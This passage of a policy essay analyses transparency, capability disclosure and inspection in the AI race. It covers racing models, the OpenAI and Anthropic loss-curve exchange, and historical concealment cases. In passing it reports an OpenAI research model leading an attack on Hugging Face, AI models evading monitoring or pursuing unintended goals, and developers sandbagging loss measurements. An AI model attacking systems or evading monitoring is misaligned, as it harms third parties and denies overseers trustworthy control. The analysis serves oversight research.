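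Under the group's *ai 2040 transparency plan*, companies would do all frontier research in special data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that every activity was logged. Weights, some datasets and a few other sensitive details would go into a database that no human could read directly. Code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems would go into a second database, and anyone could ask for material from it. The public could also buy computing time and run experiments on unfinished models. Separate data centres would serve customers, with more privacy for low-risk uses.

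To protect the weights, the research centres could send out only about one megabyte a second. People would bid for this capacity, and whatever they took out would become public. A one-terabyte file could still leave in about 12 days if it used the whole connection, so the limit mainly gives monitors time to notice a theft.

The best argument for the plan is that it would reduce the reward for racing. Many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning, but each company has an incentive to explore designs that reason in a form people can't read, in case a rival does so first. Under total transparency, a company would see whether rivals were exploring such designs, and any advantage it gained from them would pass to its competitors at once. Publication might therefore help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it changes the payoffs, which inspection alone can't do. The AI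 Futures Project also expects outside scientists to spot violations and bad safety arguments that a few overworked auditors would miss.

A METR employee makes a similar case on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Evaluators now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish, and companies can redact the result, as happened with METR's risk report. With open research, outsiders could pursue questions nobody thought to ask beforehand.

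The AI Futures Project compared its proposal with two more secretive ones, and made what it calls very rough estimates of how many algorithmic advances would leak:

| Proposal | What leaves the research centre | Share of advances leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, weights for use elsewhere, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
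| Algorithmic security | Weights for use elsewhere, but no people or messages | 14% |

Its staff say they are not security experts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the reasoning behind them is more useful. Redacting reports achieves little if researchers who know the ideas go home each night, and confining those researchers to the site would prevent outsiders from overseeing the work.

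The plan's admitted drawbacks are large. Secret projects would get most of the new algorithms, which the group accepts because it worries more about bad regulation. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably object. The METR employee calls the plan "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The employee expects the world to need a more limited system based on outside auditors.

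Publication could also speed up AI progress. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic both built on it. If all laboratories could use one another's discoveries, each might advance faster despite having less reason to invest in new ones. Plan A relies on governments to prevent this by restricting dangerous research and steering companies towards advances that are harder to copy. If the agreement later collapsed, everyone would keep the algorithms and could use some of them to improve models that are already freely available.

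Those governments would also need a way to settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and companies worldwide quickly notice. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving disagreements between governments about whether to ban such work.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, total transparency makes the security requirement easier to meet once the algorithms are public, because an inspector has less to steal. But the leading country would have to give its methods to its main rival when it joined. A country that expected to win the race would do this only if it was very worried about the technology or received something valuable in return.

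### Sharing internal models

Internal model transparency, a narrower proposal, would require a laboratory to offer a model to researchers at rival laboratories once it began using that model internally. The developer would lose exclusive use of the model for research but could keep its algorithms and data secret.

The idea addresses the fear that the first company to automate AI research will get far ahead of the rest. Suppose Anthropic has a better coding model than Google DeepMind, and DeepMind has better scientific data. Anthropic could normally use its model to speed up its work and overtake DeepMind in science. If DeepMind could use the model too, Anthropic would lose that advantage, and DeepMind might even win by combining the model with its own data. Each company would then have less reason to pay for the best research model and more reason to let someone else build it. The companies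 value one another's tools. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5.

The rule would require much less disclosure than Plan A, and one country could adopt it alone. Rival safety teams could also examine models before their public release. In July 2026 an OpenAI model meant only for research led an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and outside testers with access to it might have found the danger earlier.

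In the short term, the rule would probably speed up AI progress, because trailing laboratories could use the leader's best model to catch up. It could also make a later slowdown harder to arrange, since more companies would have to agree. If only American companies had to share, Chinese developers could keep automating research while the United States gave up some of its lead. Companies would still want to build strong coding models, because customers pay for them.

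The rule may be harder to enforce than it looks. Regulators would have to decide which companies qualify, stop developers from charging rivals absurd prices, and check that the shared model was as good as the one used internally. It is fairly simple to check that a known model is available to competitors, but proving that a company has no better model in private use would require inspecting its computers and staff, which the rule was meant to avoid.

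## When seeing a rival's progress speeds up the race

Inspection can show how far a rival has got without revealing its methods. A developer may relax if it finds its rival further behind than it feared, but it may cut safety testing to stay in front if the rival is close behind. Theorists have tried to work out when each reaction is likely. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic created a real-world example by publishing measurements of their own progress.

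### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

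A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners, because abandoning safety altogether adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any capabilities, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everyone's. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. With two teams, their formulas reduce to these choices, with safety never going above 1:

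- If nobody knows anything, each team chooses *s* = *µ*/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are known, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead in capability.

The last rule follows from what the second team could do. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, it would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it expects a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s* from the leader's AI. Overtaking is pointless as long as *s* − *Δ* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*. This means that *s* can be at most *Δ*/*e*, so a leader with a small lead has to keep its safety very low to avoid being overtaken.

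Suppose *µ* is 2, *e* is 1 and the leader's capability is 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If it can see that its rival's capability is 1.2, it cuts safety to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. But if it can see that its rival's capability is 0.3, it can be completely safe and still win. Seeing the rival's capability makes this race safer when the lead is above 0.75 and more dangerous when the lead is smaller.

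The formulas also give the average risk over every possible pair of teams:

| Maximum capability, *µ* | Enmity, *e* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's. When skill matters a lot, seeing the rival's capabilities as well as their own is usually more dangerous than knowing only their own. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner must be weak, so both teams must be weak. If they can see each other, two strong teams will also take risks when their capabilities are close. When there is less enmity and skill matters less, as in the fourth row, seeing the rival is safer. The popular summary of the paper, that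 information makes AI races more dangerous, is therefore too simple.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the first condition, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers are no longer in that condition, because they can forecast much of a model's strength from measurements taken during training. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns of the table.

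The model also leaves out agreements. Each team only responds to the others, so visibility can do harm but can't help anyone keep a promise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy may make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The table is best read as showing the harm from visibility when rivals have no agreement that it could help them keep.

### How much depends on luck

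In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and get a different answer. Two states again choose between safety and performance, but the one with the lower score may get lucky. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

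exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As *m* grows, the better performer becomes closer to certain to win, and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

If two states are equally capable and equally careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance rises to 52.5 per cent when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. When *m* is 1, the state therefore accepts a greater risk of disaster for very little improvement in its chance of winning.

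If the two rivals can see that they are level, the model implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), or complete safety if that is above 1. With enmity at 0.9, they are completely safe when *m* is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.11 when *m* is 20. Learning that they are level is the worst discovery rivals can make in the first model, but here it does no harm if luck matters enough. They still benefit from discovering that they are far apart.

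Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that letting rivals see each other's capabilities is more dangerous only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, it becomes more dangerous when decisiveness, *m*, rises above about 6. They can't measure *m* for a real race, but they suggest that it is higher when researchers are confident about how effort turns into success, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew roughly what a bomb would take and were hurrying to build one.

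AI in 2026 has features of both periods. Developers can predict some of the gains from a bigger training run, but not when they will find a new algorithm. Several companies can also sell good models at once, so coming second is not usually a disaster. It would matter far more if the first company to automate AI research could keep its lead for good. Many people at the leading companies take that possibility seriously, and that alone could make them respond to a close rival as the first model predicts.

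Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly, since a developer in second place could also lose control of a dangerous model. Emery-Xu and colleagues try an extension in which the loser's safety also counts. If the winner and loser contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows any capabilities, each state chooses only 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless it was cautious enough to choose complete safety anyway. Safety falls because each state gains less from its own care when the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

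### Followers who give up

Economists who study patents have found a case in which seeing a rival's progress ends a race. Suppose a patent is worth 10 and staying in the race for it costs 3. A firm that can't see its rival's progress and puts its own chance of winning at one half expects a return of 5, so it keeps going. If it can see that its rival is well ahead and its own chance is one in five, it expects 2 and gives up, which leaves the leader with no reason to hurry.

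Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny lead can make the follower drop out of a patent race, if both firms can see the lead and the follower has no way to jump ahead. Both know how the race would end, so the follower saves its money. Competition survives if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by making a discovery or by speeding up before the leader notices. Delays in seeing a rival's progress can therefore keep a race going.

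AI developers who fall behind are less likely to quit. The firm with the second-best model can still earn a lot from it, and new training methods have given followers many chances to overtake the leader. A government that considers AI vital to its security may keep funding a national project even when it looks hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case in which states know they are behind and choose not to race. But those states also receive civilian nuclear technology and risk international retaliation if they build a bomb, so it's hard to say how much seeing the gap contributes to their restraint.

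A follower that dropped out would relieve some of the pressure to race by letting the leader win. The leader would then have time for safety work but no obligation to do it, and its rivals would have to live with whatever it built.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. American politicians argued about a "missile gap", and the United States sped up its own missile production.

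Photographs from the first American spy satellites ended the scare. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers for these missiles to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, as Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true totals by 1961 as four Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

This is the best historical case of observation calming a fear about a rival's capability, but the calm did little to slow the race. The Kennedy administration had already decided to expand the missile force, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles, 25 times as many as it had when it learned the truth. The news didn't calm the Soviets either. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced how far ahead the United States was. The Soviets now knew their bluff had failed, and a year later they were installing missiles in Cuba.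 Many historians think Khrushchev did this partly to make up for the gap the satellites had revealed.

The photographs reassured the Americans because they had overestimated the threat. If their estimates had been right on average, a better view would have been as likely to alarm them as to reassure them. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, had the opposite effect because the Eisenhower administration had underestimated the Soviet space programme. After the launch, the administration gave new priority to its own programme, which put a satellite in orbit four months later.

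Khrushchev's boast was also an attempt to use disclosure as a weapon. A military capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, but revealing it may help a rival counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state in peacetime is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if the rival could do little in response.

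By that reasoning, a measurement of an AI model's general ability is fairly safe to reveal, since it shows what a developer has achieved without showing how. A developer might publish one to discourage competitors or impress investors, or because it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. Rivals would need other evidence to work out the motive.

### OpenAI publishes its loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Pachocki wrote that publishing these figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

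*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An evaluator gives the model the beginning of a text it has not trained on and looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The evaluator repeats this for every token and averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. For example, if a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.92)/3, or about 1.

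A summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. Converting each back into a probability makes the scale easier to grasp:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
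| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", as yet unknown |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability. Most tokens are easy to predict, so much of the later improvement must come from the hard ones.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, after February 2026. A developer would need almost three years to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier pace, but less than five months at the later one.

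The acceleration may be partly an illusion. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code and acknowledged that the sample was small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, nearly all of it through later training, so a seven-fold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI progress accelerated seven-fold.

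Pachocki used the figures to argue for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a new way to check a model's behaviour. Developers currently do this by reading the model's written reasoning, but Pachocki expected that method to become less reliable as models approached the 0.68 to 0.70 range. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while.

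### Anthropic answers in kind

Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023. It includes three models that Anthropic had not released, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic dated them to August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

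机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also said outsiders tended to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. A rival that judged Anthropic by the size of its training runs would have underestimated the company. An agreement that capped runs at 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

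The two companies' loss curves can't show which of them is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. For instance, code is often easier to predict than conversation, so a model tested on code can have a lower loss.

Differences in how models split text into tokens can also make one model look more advanced than another when it isn't. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160. Their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75, so the second model appears to be on the verge of a dangerous new level of ability.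 Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would be easy. They are probably right, because an evaluator can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead and use the same text for every company. Davidmanheim thought the proposal itself should have dealt with the problem, so that a competitor wouldn't have to explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

Kaplan's article also set out three objections to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises. The first is that loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. These are Anthropic's capability scores for four OpenAI models:

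| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with roughly the same loss.

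Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. His third is that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue goals people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

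### Looking worse on purpose

A company that cheats on a test normally wants to look better, but a cap on ability gives it a reason to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero.

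Auditors would notice that trick, but a milder one could be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one token in 20 only a tenth of the probability it otherwise would. The average loss then rises by ln(10)/20, or about 0.115. A model that should score 0.66 instead scores 0.775 and seems well within a limit of 0.70. The developer has hidden about nine months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, and later training might restore the missing ability.

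Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch much of this by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would be hard to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could disturb the measurement. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. That seems plausible for honest comparisons, but when a limit has money at stake, someone outside the company needs to run the test.

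Even if companies honestly kept to a cap on loss, much of their progress would continue. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into the stages the cap didn't cover, which would reduce the slowdown further.

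Larsen and colleagues also worry about discoveries that a company makes but can't yet use. Under a cap, researchers would still look for better training methods. If the cap ended, or if one company broke it, those methods could quickly bring capabilities to where they would have been without it. Anyone who stole the methods could also use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss because it would buy some time and companies could amend the standard as they found its faults. They would prefer a standard that also limited research into training methods, with a reasonable third party to adjudicate.

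### Reassurance or alarm?

The exchange has some features of reassurance. OpenAI gave its competitors information that companies usually keep private, and Anthropic reciprocated within two weeks, much as Osgood's GRIT strategy recommends. Ajeya Cotra of METR and several other outside researchers had welcomed OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies presented their figures as a contribution to pacing.

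The disclosures themselves were less reassuring, since each developer learned that the other had an unreleased model better than anything it was selling. OpenAI's curve accelerated steeply, and Pachocki wrote that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. A competitor that believes this has a reason to hurry. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers could read everything without revealing anything, and they now know that much lower losses are possible and what abilities may come with them.

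OpenAI and Anthropic have learned about each other's speed but not the size of the gap between them. That may have limited the damage, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model the danger comes from seeing that a race is close. But the companies need a common scale to apply a common limit, and that scale would reveal the gap. They could avoid this by having a neutral evaluator test every model on the same secret text and announce only whether it had crossed the limit. Rivals would then learn little about who was ahead until one of them came close to the limit.

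The disclosures are also weak evidence of what either company would do at that line. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI would honour a limit. It expects 60 per cent of developers who would honour one to publish their curves, and 40 per cent of those who would not to do the same, to attract staff or investors. Seeing OpenAI's curve then raises Anthropic's estimate from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If OpenAI then also postpones a valuable training run to stay within the limit, which half of the sincere developers would do but only one in 20 of the others, the estimate rises to 94 per cent.

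Faster progress in the coming months would not by itself show that the exchange had caused alarm, because OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly about nine months before it published the curve, and both companies presumably had their next models planned already. It would be stronger evidence if one of them brought a training run forward, shortened its safety tests, or cited the other's curve when asking investors or the government for money. A sudden shift of staff and chips into reinforcement learning while the companies were negotiating a limit on loss would also be a bad sign.

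To reassure the others, each company would have to do things it would rather not do. It could let an outsider run the measurements, and keep publishing them after a disappointing result or after a rival had overtaken it. It could also name the milestone it would have to reach before training a model beyond the first limit. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its recent rate, a limit of 0.70 would test the company within months, because it would have to hold back a model it already knew how to train.

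## When being watched leads to hiding

A developer that agrees to a limit may already have a project that breaks it, or one that would embarrass the company if rivals found out. Once monitoring begins, the developer must decide whether to show or hide the project. Suppose showing it means a loss of 10 from lost secrets, bad publicity and punishment. Hiding it means a loss of 2 from making the arrangements, plus a 30 per cent chance that inspectors find it anyway and impose a penalty of 20. The average loss from hiding is therefore 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8, which is less than 10, so the developer hides the project.

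Better inspectors could change that decision by raising the chance of detection above the break-even point of 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, hiding costs 12, so the developer is better off owning up. Reducing the cost of showing below 8 would also work, for instance by not punishing developers that report themselves. Many competition authorities already make cartels a similar offer, where the first member to confess can escape a fine.

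Neither remedy always works:

| Situation | Cost of showing | Cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 8 | Hide |
| Detection rises to 50% | 10 | 12 | Show |
| Self-reports go unpunished, which saves 5 | 5 | 8 | Show |
| Detection rises to 50%, but the developer spends 3 more on hiding and cuts it to 20% | 10 | 9 | Hide |
| Detection rises to 50%, and the developer would lose a project worth 6 if it confessed or inspectors caught it | 16 | 15 | Hide |

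Leniency can also encourage developers to start forbidden projects. Suppose such a project earns its developer 7 before anyone learns of it. With the original losses of 8 and 10, the project isn't worth starting. If the developer loses only 5 by confessing, it can start the project, report it and come out 2 ahead. An amnesty is therefore safer if it covers only projects that began before the agreement.

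### India learns what satellites can see

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Washington feared that Pakistan would answer a test with its own. Burr (2013) uses declassified records to describe how Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would "backfire". President Clinton then telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, who said that India would act "responsibly", and India did not test.

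In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) writes that many observers credited the American protest with stopping the test. Burr gives the protest less credit, writing that Rao had authorised the preparations but did not intend to carry out the test, partly because he had doubts about nuclear weapons himself.

In May 1998 a new Indian government did conduct nuclear tests, and American intelligence agencies had no warning. Burr writes that the Indians had learned from 1995 and earlier episodes to conceal their preparations far better. Best says only that the protest may have shown them something about what the United States could detect. The photograph wasn't the only sign that the United States was watching, since *The New York Times* reported within days of Wisner's meeting that American officials suspected a test was coming.

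The Americans also missed much that India had not hidden. The governing party's manifesto had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons. Satellite pictures could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said the agencies collected many more images than they could examine.

Still, India's response shows why better detection may not last. A party that is caught can study how it was detected and put more effort into hiding. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a related dilemma, in which a state that discloses evidence of cheating may make the next violation harder to detect. An AI monitor could announce a violation without revealing the evidence, but rivals would then have to take its word. The problem is smaller if the parties agree on the methods in advance, because an inspector who finds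 something with a known instrument reveals little about how to avoid detection.

### Iraq hides its own disarmament

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more resources into his nuclear programme and moved it underground. International inspectors did not discover the secret work until after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council then banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and made relief from severe economic sanctions depend on its cooperation with inspectors.

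Iraq's leaders decided to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. They secretly destroyed most of the rest in 1991, along with records that could have proved the destruction, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). When Iraq later tried to show that it had disarmed, it had no convincing evidence.

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003. Pauly uses them to argue that Iraqi leaders feared that confessing would bring more punishment. New admissions might anger Washington and embarrass France and Russia, which wanted to ease the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained that the Americans had given Iraq nothing in return for its weapons, "not even a piece of bread".

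In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials quickly listed the secrets he knew, then admitted them and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm Kamil owned. This is good evidence for Pauly's view, because the officials confessed as soon as they thought they had little left to hide.

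The confession did them little good. It revealed work on biological bombs and missile warheads that the UN had not suspected, and Western analysts concluded that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea of lifting sanctions if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating.

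Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the fear of punishment. Coe and Vaynman stress Saddam's personal safety. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or the security office that guarded him and concealed weapons work, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its own officials, some of whom feared that Saddam would punish them even for disclosures he had authorised. Saddam also had reasons to keep secrets for later. *Regime Strategic Intent*, from the American investigation after the 2003 invasion, found that his lieutenants understood he wanted to revive the weapons work once sanctions ended.

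These motives could all have operated at once. A promise of leniency would have addressed only some of them, and only if Iraq believed it. Iraq's destruction of records is also relevant to AI, because a developer that deletes a forbidden model in private can't easily prove that it kept no copy. An agreement should therefore require the developer to preserve its records and let inspectors watch the deletion.

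### The Soviet biological laboratories

While Gorbachev was letting American seismologists work near a nuclear test site, his government was running a vast secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then built up much of the programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The seismologists' access was therefore not good evidence that the Soviet government was honest in general.

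Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States, including about a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict the government's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry dropped the idea the next day.

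Britain and the United States protested privately in May, and the Soviet government denied everything. An official named Kanatjan Alibekov delivered the written reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true", as quoted by CISSM (2013), a research centre in Maryland.

Each denial had made it harder to confess, and by 1990 a confession would have exposed 15 years of treaty violations and the lies that covered them. Officials even deceived one another, and a letter to Gorbachev that May gave him a selective history of the programme. The Soviet Union also had a working programme to lose, whereas Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons by the end of 1991. Leniency alone may not persuade a government to confess if it wants to keep what it is hiding.

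In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of Biopreparat's institutes. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute the hosts claimed a quarantine to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Hoffman writes that the experts left even more suspicious.

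President Boris Yeltsin admitted the past violations in 1992, and Russia agreed to let visitors into any non-military biological site. British and American officials visited four facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. One was an institute that the 1991 team had already seen. The visitors never got into the military laboratories, and the process lapsed in 1996.

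The visits did confirm much of what Pasechnik had said, and they helped push Yeltsin towards his admission. But the visitors relied heavily on Pasechnik to tell them what to look for, and would have learned much less from access alone. Alibekov, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later defected too and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. This experience is another reason for AI inspectors to protect employees who speak to them, and to collect computing records from the start instead of asking for them after months of negotiation.

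Honest hosts disliked the inspections as well. Moscow insisted on return visits, and in 1994 a Russian team went to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. The company worried so much about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the team in. The drug industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject a proposed inspection system for the biological weapons convention in 2001.

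### Workers behind a curtain

Governments and companies depend on employees both to carry out inspections and to hide things from inspectors. Ethan Bernstein of Harvard studied how employees respond to being watched at one of the world's largest mobile-phone factories, in southern China, where managers had a clear view of the production lines. Student researchers who took jobs there found that workers knew faster methods than the official ones. When managers came near, the workers went back to the official methods, which saved them from having to explain the faster ones.

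*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes an experiment in which a phone factory hung curtains around four of its 32 production lines for five months. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent. The workers could try out and share improvements without an audience, and managers could still count the finished phones. Social Science Space (2012) quotes Bernstein's conclusion that people may respond to greater visibility with "hiding behavior and encryption".

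The study covered only a few lines in one factory, and the curtains hid workers from their own bosses rather than from outsiders. Lower output would also be a much smaller problem under an agreement meant to slow development. The loss of candour might still carry over to AI developers. Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014) summarises Bernstein's finding that employees who feel exposed hide anything unusual, even if harmless, to avoid having to explain it. AI researchers who expect inspectors to read every message might stop writing down their doubts about a model, which are among the most useful things an inspector could find.

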